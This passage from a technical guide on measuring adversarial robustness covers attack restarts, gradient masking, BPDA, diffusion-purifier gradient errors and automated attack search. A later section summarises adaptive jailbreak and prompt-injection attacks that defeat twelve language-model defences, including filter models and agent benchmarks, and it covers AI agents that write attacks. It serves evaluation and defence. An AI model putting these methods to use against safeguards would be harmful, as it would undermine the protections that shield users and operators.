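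The tester can safely assume that runs are independent if the network is deterministic and each starting point is drawn at random. But p is unknown and varies between images. Suppose 100 images have survived so far. On 20 of them each run succeeds with probability 20%, on 30 with probability 0.1%, and the other 50 are truly robust. After 20 restarts the attack will have broken about 20 images, and another 20 restarts will break about one more. The curve then looks flat with 79 images left, but 29 of those still have adversarial examples, and 5,000 restarts would break almost all 29.

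On average, each new restart breaks no more additional images than the one before it, because the easy images are broken first. This makes the curve against restarts more predictable in shape than the curve against iterations, where a run can progress slowly for hundreds of steps before it crosses a decision boundary.

The two curves can also differ. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a CIFAR-10 network whose robust accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack had 100 steps and no restarts. An outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and got 52.9%. He used 1,000 of the test images, and the choice of images could explain a point or two of the difference, but probably not all of it.

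Carlini and colleagues report that using at least 10 random starting points has worked well in earlier research. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) recommends repeating any attack with random starts several times on each sample, and notes that the number of steps an attack needs varies substantially between defences.

### The logit pairing case

In 2018, attacks with more steps and restarts overturned a prominent claim of robustness. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed training a network to give similar logits to pairs of images, which in the main version were an image and its adversarial counterpart. The paper reported that this raised accuracy on ImageNet under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. It also proposed two versions that needed less compute and no adversarial examples in training. Clean logit pairing pairs unmodified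 images, and logit squeezing keeps the logits small.

*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested these methods with larger compute budgets. Kannan and colleagues had not released networks for the two versions that need less compute to train, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own. On MNIST they used an L∞ limit of 0.3 and 1,000 test images, and searched over step sizes and iteration counts before adding restarts.

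| MNIST network | 40 small steps, 1 run | 200 large steps, 1 run | 200 large steps, 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The first column uses the default settings, with steps of 0.01. The large steps were about 0.2, and because the step size and the number of iterations changed together, the table can't separate their effects. The two methods that need less computation lost almost all their apparent robustness, while adversarial training kept most of its robustness. A network trained with adversarial logit pairing on otherwise clean images also stayed robust on MNIST, with 88.9% accuracy under attack. But on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the accuracy under attack of a network that Kannan and colleagues had released fell from 31.8% to 10.0%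 with more and larger steps, and to 3.6% with 100 restarts.

To see why restarts mattered so much, Mosbach and colleagues recorded the final loss of all 10,000 runs on individual images. With ten classes, a cross-entropy loss above −log 0.1 (about 2.3) guarantees a wrong label, because the correct class then has a probability below one tenth and some other class must have a higher one. For some images, only a small fraction of the runs reached that level. Training had created many local maxima in the loss surface, and most runs ended at low ones.

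The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 4.7 points lower after 10,000 runs of the attack than after one, so even for a defence that survives the test, an accurate figure may require many restarts.

### Averaging over a defence's randomness

Some defences add random noise to the input or to the network's internal values. The gradient then changes every time the attacker computes it, and a step that follows one draw may be useless for the next. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation: at each step the attacker computes the gradient for M random draws and follows the average,

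g = (1/M) · Σₘ gradient of the loss at x under draw m

The noise in g shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, so halving it takes four times as many passes through the network. A 100-step attack with M = 10 computes 1,000 gradients per image for each restart.

A tester can choose M the same way as the number of iterations, by raising it and checking whether the attack's success rate changes. *QShield* used 10 draws per step, and raising that to 30 changed the success rate of a 100-step PGD attack by between −1.1 and +0.4 points. Ten draws were enough there, but a noisier defence could need more.

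Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the randomness to a single draw, which makes the defence deterministic, and attacking that version before spending compute on averaging. If the attack still fails, the randomness probably isn't the reason, and the attack itself is likely to be broken.

Restarts create the opposite problem with these defences. Suppose a network mislabels a particular image 5% of the time because of its own noise. Fifty attempts will then produce at least one wrong label 92% of the time, even if the attack contributes nothing. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* warns of this accidental drop and avoids it by using a fixed set of noise draws for each attack. Another option is to run each finished adversarial example through the network several more times. *QShield* used 20 passes, which gives the measured accuracy on a single image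 a standard error of at most 0.11. That error is large for one image, but much of it averages out over thousands.

### Steps, passes, queries and processor time

Two attacks with the same number of iterations can differ greatly in cost. The main units each leave something out:

- Iterations are easy to report, but one iteration may involve a single gradient or several.
- Forward and backward passes count how often the attack runs the network and how often it computes a gradient.
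- Queries count calls to the model, which is the natural unit for a black-box attack. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) describes an earlier use of the Square attack on an MNIST network in which 50 restarts of 20,000 queries made a budget of 1,000,000.
- Processor time is what the tester pays for, but it depends on the hardware and the code.
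- Floating-point operations (FLOPs) count the arithmetic itself, so they don't depend on the hardware.

Liu and colleagues, who built AutoAE, counted gradient evaluations. This works for their pool of gradient attacks but would give a count of zero for Square, which uses no gradients. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) counts forward and backward passes separately. On one CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack took 51.2 million forward passes and 12.9 million backward passes (about 5,100 and 1,300 per test image). The paper's own attack reached a slightly lower robust accuracy (65.78% against 65.88%) with 4.5 million forward and 2.2 million backward passes.

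Much of that saving came from dividing the compute unevenly among images. The attack drops the images that look hardest to break, judged by their loss, and the share it drops grows with each restart. It also chooses starting points based on what worked on other images. Dropped images count as survivors, so the result is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy. But masking can also cause a low loss, so the attack may drop images that another method would break.

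Counting FLOPs lets us compare attacks that use a network in different ways. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) does this for attacks on language models. It estimates a forward pass at 2 FLOPs per parameter per token and a backward pass at about twice that, then adds the computation used by any other models in the attack. Success rates on language models are usually reported with a limit on the number of attempts, which treats every attempt as if it took the same amount of computation. On one version of the Tulu 3 model, a gradient-based attack succeeded on 52% of the test behaviours within ten steps and a template-based attack on 67%, but the gradient-based attack needed about 13 times as much computation as the template-based one to reach 50%.

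A tester who wants a tight upper bound on robustness has no reason to prefer an attack just because it uses less compute. Compute use matters when the tester is estimating how much an attacker would need, or when a developer claims that one attack is stronger than another.

### Unequal budgets and faulty libraries

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough comparison of attacks under equal budgets. It covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks, from six public libraries and from the attacks' original developers. Each attack could use at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, forward and backward combined, which is 1,000 iterations for an attack that makes one of each per iteration. A wrapper around the network counted the passes and cut off any attack that reached the limit. It kept the best adversarial example found up to then, whereas many libraries return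 the last one, which may be worse.

The benchmark gives each attack an optimality score, based on how the model's robust accuracy under that attack falls as ε grows. It compares this curve with the best results from all the attacks combined. An attack scores 100% if it always matches the smallest known change to the input.

Implementations of the same attack can score very differently when run with their default settings and the same cap on passes through the network. On CIFAR-10 under the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9% and the version in the ART library scored 26%. ART's version defaulted to five restarts instead of one, and the extra restarts used up the passes at large perturbation limits before the attack could search smaller ones. This isn't an error in ART, and the restarts might have helped with a higher cap.

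On ImageNet, the original version scored only 36.2% under L2 and 39.1% under L∞, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 95.9% and 97%. The original used the cross-entropy loss by default, and AdvLib used the DLR loss.

The benchmark also shows that one attack can make more passes than another and still take less time. Against the CIFAR-10 networks under L∞, AdvLib's PGD made 1,990 passes per image and took 282 seconds, while Auto-PGD made about 1,530 passes and took 712 seconds.

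Cinà, Rony and colleagues also found programming errors. One attack crashed unless every image in the batch was misclassified at the start, and others failed because of indexing mistakes. Poor defaults are harder to notice than crashes because they produce a plausible result with no warning.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) identify three recurring flaws in how researchers evaluate attacks: mismatched models and metrics, library code that nobody has checked against the original, and unequal computational budgets. They warn that a model may pass a test with a weak attack and still be easy to fool in practice. They advise testers to audit an implementation before relying on it, particularly in safety-critical or regulatory work. A test report should therefore name the library and its version, and list any settings left at their defaults.

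### A stopping rule fixed in advance

More searching can only lower the robust accuracy figure, so a developer who wants a high one has a reason to stop early. Writing down the stopping rule before the first run removes that choice. A workable rule, built on the doubling test, might be:

1. Choose the attack, the inputs and ε, and start with enough steps to cover a distance of at least 2ε.
2. Double the iterations until two doublings in a row each lower robust accuracy by less than 0.5 points.
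3. Do the same with restarts, beginning with 10.
4. Count every adversarial example from every run, including the early ones, under the per-input worst-case rule.
5. Stop at a fixed maximum number of forward and backward passes. If the curve is still falling at that point, say so next to the figure.

The threshold of 0.5 points is arbitrary, and earlier cases show that it could end testing too soon. The CIFAR-10 network from the pre-training study lost 4.3 points between one run and 1,000 restarts. That averages 0.43 points over each of about ten doublings, so the rule could have stopped the test long before 1,000 restarts. The adversarially trained MNIST network lost even less per doubling, about 0.35 points. A stricter threshold would catch more of these slow declines, but each doubling takes as much additional compute as all the previous restarts combined.

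A rule of this kind also cannot show that the tester chose the wrong attack. Liu, Cheng and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 defence with a reported robust accuracy of 77.68%. PGD with 100 iterations per image, split over four restarts, lowered it to 52.77%. The same number of iterations from better starting points lowered it to 19.73%, and AutoAttack lowered it to 1.35%.

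## Checking whether an attack failed for the wrong reason

A network can keep high accuracy under attack because it is robust or because the attack could not work on it. The second case is usually due to gradient masking, where the model's gradients point the attack in the wrong direction or stop its progress. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows directly from a defence's design.

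### How gradients stop being useful

Some defences include a step that gives gradient-based attacks no gradient to follow. Suppose the two-feature classifier rounds each feature to the nearest tenth before computing its score, 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.3. A tiny change to x₁ then usually leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD starting from (0.5, 0.5) never moves, although the classifier still gets (0.4, 0.6) wrong. JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels use the same kind of rounding.

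Randomness is a second cause. It changes the gradient at every call, so the attack has to average the gradient over many draws.

A third problem is that long computations can make gradients extremely small or large. The gradient through a chain of steps is the product of the gradients of the individual steps. If each of 100 steps halves the gradient, it ends up about 10^30 times smaller, and if each doubles it, about 10^30 times larger. Defences that clean up an image by running a network repeatedly are prone to this.

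The loss can also saturate. For example, multiplying the two-feature classifier's score by 1,000 made the gradient round to zero. Ordinary training can mask gradients even when the model has no unusual component, as logit pairing did by creating many low peaks in the loss. Masking can also inflate the CLEVER score, which uses gradients to estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

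### Restoring the gradient

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits set by each defence's developers. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the tests did not disprove the claims made for them.

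For non-differentiable steps, the main tool was backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the complete defence on the forward pass, so it sees the true output. On the backward pass, where it computes the gradient, it replaces the troublesome step g with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Many defences only clean the image slightly, so g(x) ≈ x, and the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

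gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at g(x)

In the rounding example, this restores the slopes of 2 and −1. One FGSM step with ε = 0.1 then reaches (0.4, 0.6), and the classifier outputs B. The restored gradient is only approximate, so BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack. The stand-in must be used only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it on both passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times weaker against another, presumably because the stand-in had changed the model under attack.

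| Defence | What hides the gradient | Reported accuracy under attack | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Each pixel value becomes a row of zeros and ones | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Same | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, strongest version | Non-differentiable and random steps | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
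| PixelDefend | A long clean-up computation | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training without the thermometer encoding kept 47% accuracy at the same limit, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. The developers of random resizing had dismissed an attack that accounted for more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack by averaging over the random choices. They counted an image as broken only if the network misclassified it in all ten random draws, so that occasional errors caused by the randomness would not count.

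The partly broken defence, Defense-GAN, replaces each image with a similar one from a generative network. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images this network can generate. A perfect version of the defence would leave these examples unchanged, but the real version searches imperfectly and often altered them. The team therefore used BPDA instead, which succeeded on only 45% of images.

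### Five checks, in order

Carlini and colleagues turned such warning signs into a checklist. Its main tests for a failed attack fit into five steps:

1. **Remove the perturbation limit.** The attack should succeed on every input, since it may now turn the image into one of another class. Even an L∞ limit of 0.5 lets it turn every image into the same plain grey, so no network can do better than guessing. If any input survives without a limit, the attack is faulty, because an adversarial example certainly exists.
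2. **Raise ε in stages.** Every change allowed at a small ε is also allowed at a larger one, so the success rate should never fall. If it falls, the attack is missing adversarial examples that it found under a tighter limit. A long flat stretch below 100% suggests that it has stalled.
3. **Compare with a single-step attack.** PGD should beat FGSM. If it doesn't, it is probably stuck at a poor local solution or has the wrong step size, and a plot of the loss at each iteration can help show which.
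4. **Compare with black-box attacks.** These should do worse than a white-box attack, which has more information. If they do better, the model is probably masking its gradients. The comparison should include adversarial examples made on a similar undefended model, a gradient-free search, an attack that sees only the predicted label, and at least 10,000 random perturbations per input.
5. **Switch the defence off.** The attack should easily break the same network without the components meant to protect it. If it still fails, another component or a programming error is blocking it.

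The stuck attack on the saturated two-feature classifier fails even with no limit on perturbation size, so the first check reveals the problem, though a plot of accuracy against iterations does not.

The fourth check is to compare results input by input. Suppose a white-box attack breaks inputs 1 to 50 out of 100 and a black-box attack breaks inputs 31 to 60. The white-box attack has the higher success rate, but it missed ten inputs that an attack with less information broke. Carlini and colleagues advise looking for what such inputs have in common. The same warning sign appeared in the developers' own tests of thermometer encoding, where a white-box attack left accuracy at 80% but adversarial examples copied from another model lowered it to 67%.

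A white-box attack can outperform a gradient-free attack even when both are failing. Gradient-free attacks currently do badly on randomised models, so doing better than them there is weak evidence that the white-box attack works.

### Indicators and repairs

The checklist can show that an attack is failing without identifying the cause. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, proposed six automatic indicators, each with a fix.

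| Indicator | When it triggers | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average across 100 random points very close to the input | Average over random draws |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example on the way but returned a later point that isn't one | Return the best point found |
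| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten iterations account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Add iterations or change the step size |
| Transfer failure | The example fools the simplified model used for the attack but not the real one | Attack all parts of the defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails with no perturbation limit | Change the loss |

The tester computes the first two indicators on a small random sample (ten inputs in the experiments) and makes any repairs they call for before running the full attack. The next three come from the record of the full run. If none of them triggers and the attack still fails, the tester runs it again without a limit on the size of the perturbation. The last two repairs are hard to automate because someone has to work out what the attack should be optimising.

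Pintor and colleagues applied the procedure to seven defences, using 100 test images for each. They also ran Auto-PGD with both of its losses. The table gives the robust accuracy under each attack.

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
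| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector based on nearby predictions | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Adaptive step sizes were enough to break the ensemble defence, whose developers had used only ten steps of PGD. For other defences, the choice of loss mattered more. The DLR loss worked better against distillation, which saturates the cross-entropy loss, but much worse against the two defences that detect and reject suspicious inputs. Neither version of Auto-PGD came close to the repaired attack on JPEG compression, because Auto-PGD cannot attack a non-differentiable defence directly and had to use examples made on the undefended network. Even the repaired attacks may overestimate robustness, because two indicators still triggered after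 the repairs for k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest values in each layer.

The indicators flagged no problem on two networks that Pintor and colleagues used as controls, one with no defence and one with adversarial training. But on five robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard, Auto-PGD without a limit on the perturbation size failed on two to five of the ten inputs. Pintor and colleagues call the robustness figures for these models unreliable. This seems too strong, because an attack can fail far from the original image and still search well within 8/255 of it. Stronger ensembles of gradient attacks have since barely changed the scores of most leading models. The warning is a reason to try another loss, but it doesn't measure how far the robust accuracy would fall.

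### Wrongly computed gradients in tests of diffusion purifiers

Sometimes the defence has a usable gradient, but the tester's code computes it wrongly. Diffusion-based purification adds random noise to an image, removes the noise in many small steps with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into images), then classifies the result. DiffPure, the best-known version, was originally reported to have 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025).

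The identity stand-in works poorly for diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that these purifiers substantially alter even clean images, whereas blurring and JPEG compression leave an image nearly unchanged. An attacker therefore needs the real gradient through every purification step, and DiffPure uses about 100 steps on CIFAR-10. Storing every intermediate calculation takes too much memory, so testers save only the image after each step and recompute the rest on the backward pass. The gradient is correct only if the recomputation exactly repeats the original calculation.

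In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in every earlier implementation of this method they examined. In some, the two passes rounded the time of each step differently. In a test on one image with DiffPure's standard settings, the resulting error was as large as the correct gradient. Code for purifiers that use the original image as a guide left out the part of the gradient that passes through the guide. Earlier tests also averaged over only 10 to 20 random draws, although the noise in the gradient kept shrinking until about 64 draws.

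When Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure with corrected gradients, its robust accuracy fell to 48.05%, from 62.11% in an earlier evaluation, even though the new attack used only ten steps. They tested 256 images, which gives a standard error of about three percentage points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

That test still purified each finished adversarial example only once, although the result varies from one purification to the next. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had argued in *DiffHammer* that a single evaluation underestimates the risk from an attacker who resubmits the same image. They counted an attack as successful if any of ten purifications led to a wrong label, and their attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 22.66% under this rule. Kassis and colleagues reran the attack with corrected gradients under the same rule, and accuracy fell to 10.16%. Without an attack,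 accuracy under this rule is 89.06%, so the purifier's randomness explains little of the drop.

DiffPure does better if it takes a majority vote over ten purifications. Its robust accuracy is then 39.45% under AutoAttack with corrected gradients and 72.27% under AutoAttack with the identity stand-in (BPDA). A tester who relied on BPDA would have overstated robust accuracy by about 33 percentage points.

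The largest fall was for MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide, so gradient code that ignores the guide misses all of the input's influence on the output. The developers had reported 92.67%, but Kassis and colleagues found 2.73% when a single error in 128 purifications counted as a failure, and 25.78% with a majority vote. They changed the evaluation rule as well as the gradients, so the gradient error doesn't account for the whole difference. The majority-vote figure is the fairer comparison because one unlucky purification can't decide the result.

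Kassis and colleagues also used smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels to lower DiffPure's accuracy under majority voting to about 3%. That attack limits how different the image looks, rather than its L∞ distance from the original, so it tests a different threat model. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for two standard purifiers under the same attack, and better results for its own defence.

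Kassis and colleagues checked their code by confirming that its gradients matched those from a fully differentiable version of the purifier. Any tester who writes memory-saving gradient code can make the same comparison on a chain short enough to fit in memory.

### A correct gradient towards a harmless target

An attack with accurate gradients can also fail if its loss rewards the wrong outcome. Dummy-class defences, for example, add a dummy class for each real class, so a network for ten classes produces 20 scores. Training steers adversarial examples towards the dummy class paired with their correct class, and the defence converts that dummy class back to the real one before giving its answer.

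Suppose "cat" has a score of 5, its partner 1 and "dog" 2. An attack that lowers "cat" to 3 and raises its partner to 4 has done what an ordinary loss rewards, since "cat" no longer has the highest score. But the defence converts the partner to "cat" and is still right. To cause an error, the attack has to push some other class above both:

max(z_cat, z_partner) < highest score among all other classes

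*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a loss for this condition. The loss pushes down both scores, with more weight on whichever is currently higher. Yu, Feng and colleagues tested it on networks with three versions of the defence, at an L∞ limit of 8/255.

| Training method combined with dummy classes | Dataset | AutoAttack | DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 58.61% | 29.52% |
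| MART | CIFAR-10 | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| Consistency training | CIFAR-10 | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-100 | 25.20% | 10.55% |

The figures in the last column come from 1,000 iterations that also target particular wrong classes. A plain run of 100 iterations had already lowered the first network's accuracy to 32.01%, so the new loss accounts for most of the difference. A chart in the same paper gives slightly different figures for that network, 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under DAWA, but the gap is similar.

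There is no reason to expect indicators that look for zero or unstable gradients to trigger on such a defence. Removing the perturbation limit might expose the problem, as it did for deep neural rejection, where the original attack got stuck in the class reserved for suspicious inputs. But even with that warning, the tester still has to understand the defence well enough to design a new attack against it.

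Passing every check does not prove that a defence would withstand attacks nobody has tried. Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and expect some completely ineffective defences to satisfy all of it. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which can find known kinds of bug but cannot show that a program has none. They also cite an earlier finding that testers can follow the published guidelines and still overestimate robustness.

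## Expert adaptive attacks and repeatable automated procedures

An assessor needs two laboratories that test the same network against the same requirement to get nearly the same figure. A fixed set of attacks nearly achieves this. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack, which is such a set, "user-independent", as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* notes. But the strongest evidence against a defence has often come from an expert's adaptive attack, and a different expert might design a weaker attack or fail to find one that works.

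### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

Almost no developers of defences ran adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Madry checked whether these tests were good enough. They took 13 defences from leading machine learning conferences, chosen to cover different ideas, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13 with well-known techniques. The developers of 12 defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other team did not reply.

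Tramèr and colleagues followed roughly the same steps each time:

1. Read the paper and the code, and list reasons why the defence might still fail.
2. Test those ideas with small experiments.
3. Write a loss that gradient descent can follow and that is higher only when the attack is closer to succeeding.
4. Choose a method for optimising that loss.
5. Work out why the attack fell short, and repeat.

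The researchers attacking the defences started with attacks close to plain gradient descent and added complexity only when those failed, because it is easier to see why a simple attack isn't working. Their final attacks were simpler than the ones the defences' developers had tried. Many developers had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and reused it without considering how the new defence differed.

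Six themes recurred, but the most common, attacking the whole defence including any processing of the input, applied to only seven of the 13 defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### One defence worked through

Their attack on k-winners-take-all shows what the expert contributes. This defence keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 and the layer produces 0.90, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.10, it passes on 0.90, 0.80, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 0.81, the layer passes on 0.90, 0, 0.81 and 0, so two of the four outputs jump. The developers wanted these jumps because they make the gradient useless to an attacker. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with this defence, the developers reported 50.0% robust accuracy at an L∞ limit of 8/255.

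Tramèr and colleagues found several warning signs in the original tests. The attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. Attacks designed to minimise L2 distance did almost as well under the L∞ limit as attacks designed for L∞, which suggests the L∞ attacks weren't working properly. The only black-box test reused adversarial examples made against a separately trained network, and such examples often fail when the two networks differ internally.

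They then ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. In a plot of the network's scores near a test image, the scores repeatedly stayed roughly level and then jumped, even though the plot covered input changes of at most 0.1%. The attack behaved this way because the gradient, though correct, described only the small plateau around the current point.

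The attack needed the slope over a wider distance, which an attacker can estimate by comparing the loss L at two separated points:

average slope ≈ [L(x + δ) − L(x − δ)] / 2δ

For example, suppose the loss is x rounded down to the nearest tenth. At x = 0.45 the gradient is zero, but with δ = 0.2 the formula gives (0.6 − 0.2)/0.4 = 1. An image has thousands of values, so Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 20,000 random perturbations at every step. After 100 steps, or about two million evaluations of the network per image, the network's robust accuracy was 0.16%. A different network with adversarial training alone kept 44% under AutoAttack at the same limit, so adding k-winners-take-all appears to have removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training.

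The same attack would not have broken every other defence. One of the 13 was a detector that adds noise to an image and rejects it if the network's scores shift too much. Its reported detection rate was 71.4%. The developers had already tried an attack that averaged over the noise, but it failed because its loss pushed the network towards unusually high confidence, which the detector picked up. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the logits of the adversarial image match those of an ordinary image from another class. Combined with averaging, this fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of the images.

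### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets a language model to produce content it should refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Such tests typically used a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack run with little computation.

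For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. Their automated attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning or a search guided by a language model. Each ran in a loop that proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. The reinforcement learning attack had 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case. They allowed plenty of computation because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break the defence at all, not how little computation it would take. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, since an automated grader can mark an attack as successful when it hasn't achieved its goal.

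| Type of defence | Defences | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the model's instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate filter model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
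| A check that the attacker is not meant to know about | MELON | 95% |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, also relies on a hidden check. The attack made the model perform a different task from the one assigned, with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

Attacks on MetaSecAlign had a reported success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out tasks such as handling email while an attacker tries to misdirect it. The adaptive attack raised this to 96%. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it, which separates the effect of knowing the defence from the effect of searching harder.

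Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They beat all 40 challenges, which covered various defences, models and tasks. On a subset of scenarios, the participants succeeded in 100% and the automated search in 69%. The 100% combines all participants' efforts, so it doesn't show that one hired expert would beat the search. Still, people matter more here than with images, where experts write attack code rather than edit pixels by hand.

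These results refute the developers' claims, but they can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences. They warn that the figures are not necessarily comparable.

### Searching a fixed space of attacks

Many expert attacks reuse the same parts, and a program can try combinations of them. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built a tool called A³ that does this. Its search space has three parts:

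- attack algorithms and their settings, including PGD, Auto-PGD, FAB and Square
- changes that make the network easier to attack, such as removing a layer or using a smooth stand-in on the backward pass
- loss functions, with or without a particular wrong label as the target

A³ first runs a standard attack to find out which changes to the network make it easier to attack. The adversarial examples still have to fool the original network, not just the altered copy. A³ then tries 64 attacks on 100 images, keeps the best quarter and tests these on twice as many images, repeating until one attack remains. It adds that attack to its list and searches again on the images that attack failed on. With the default settings, this produces a sequence of three attacks.

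Yao and colleagues compared A³ with AutoAttack on 24 defences. A³ broke between 3.0 and 50.8 percentage points more of the images on ten of them and did about as well on the rest. On five leading models from the RobustBench leaderboard, the two tools' results differed by no more than 0.1 points. The gains came from defences with masked gradients, random elements or detectors, which usually need an expert. For three such defences, A³ could also be compared with an expert attack.

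| Defence | AutoAttack | A³, standard settings | Expert attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Detector by Hu and colleagues | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.64% | 39.54% | 31.6% |

For k-winners-take-all, Yao and colleagues removed from the search space the type of attack that had broken the defence, and A³ found another way to break it. With eight attacks in the sequence instead of three, A³ also lowered the figure for the last detector to 26.87%, below the developers' own result.

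Tramèr and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic about automation, at least for an assessor who only needs to know whether a claimed robust accuracy of 50% is false. AutoAttack alone would have refuted that claim for k-winners-take-all. But Yao and colleagues built A³'s search space with hindsight, by studying published expert attacks. They say the space is inherently incomplete and that experts will still have to design new kinds of attack.

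A³ gives repeatable results when the settings are the same, with a standard deviation below 0.2 points across three independent runs on the same model. With the standard settings, a search took between 40 minutes and 17 hours on one graphics card. But the time allowed per image can affect the result far more than random variation does. At a limit of 4/255, A³ estimated the robust accuracy of a network with k-winners-take-all and adversarial training at 63.56%, but at 17.70% when given more time per image. Two laboratories could therefore use the same tool correctly and differ by about 46 points if the procedure didn't fix the time limit.

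### AI agents that write attacks

An AI agent isn't limited to a fixed list of parts, because it can read a defence's code and write new code to attack it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents do this against defences for image classifiers. The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the perturbation limit. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on unaltered ones. An earlier version of the paper (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) described this design.

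The benchmark has 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse, and 51 real implementations from published research. Results published in July 2025 show a wide gap between the two groups.

| Agent | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

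The two Claude models scored almost the same on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. An assessor who chose an agent by its exercise score could easily pick the weaker one. Agents have become much more capable since mid-2025, so 37% is best treated as a lower bound for current ones.

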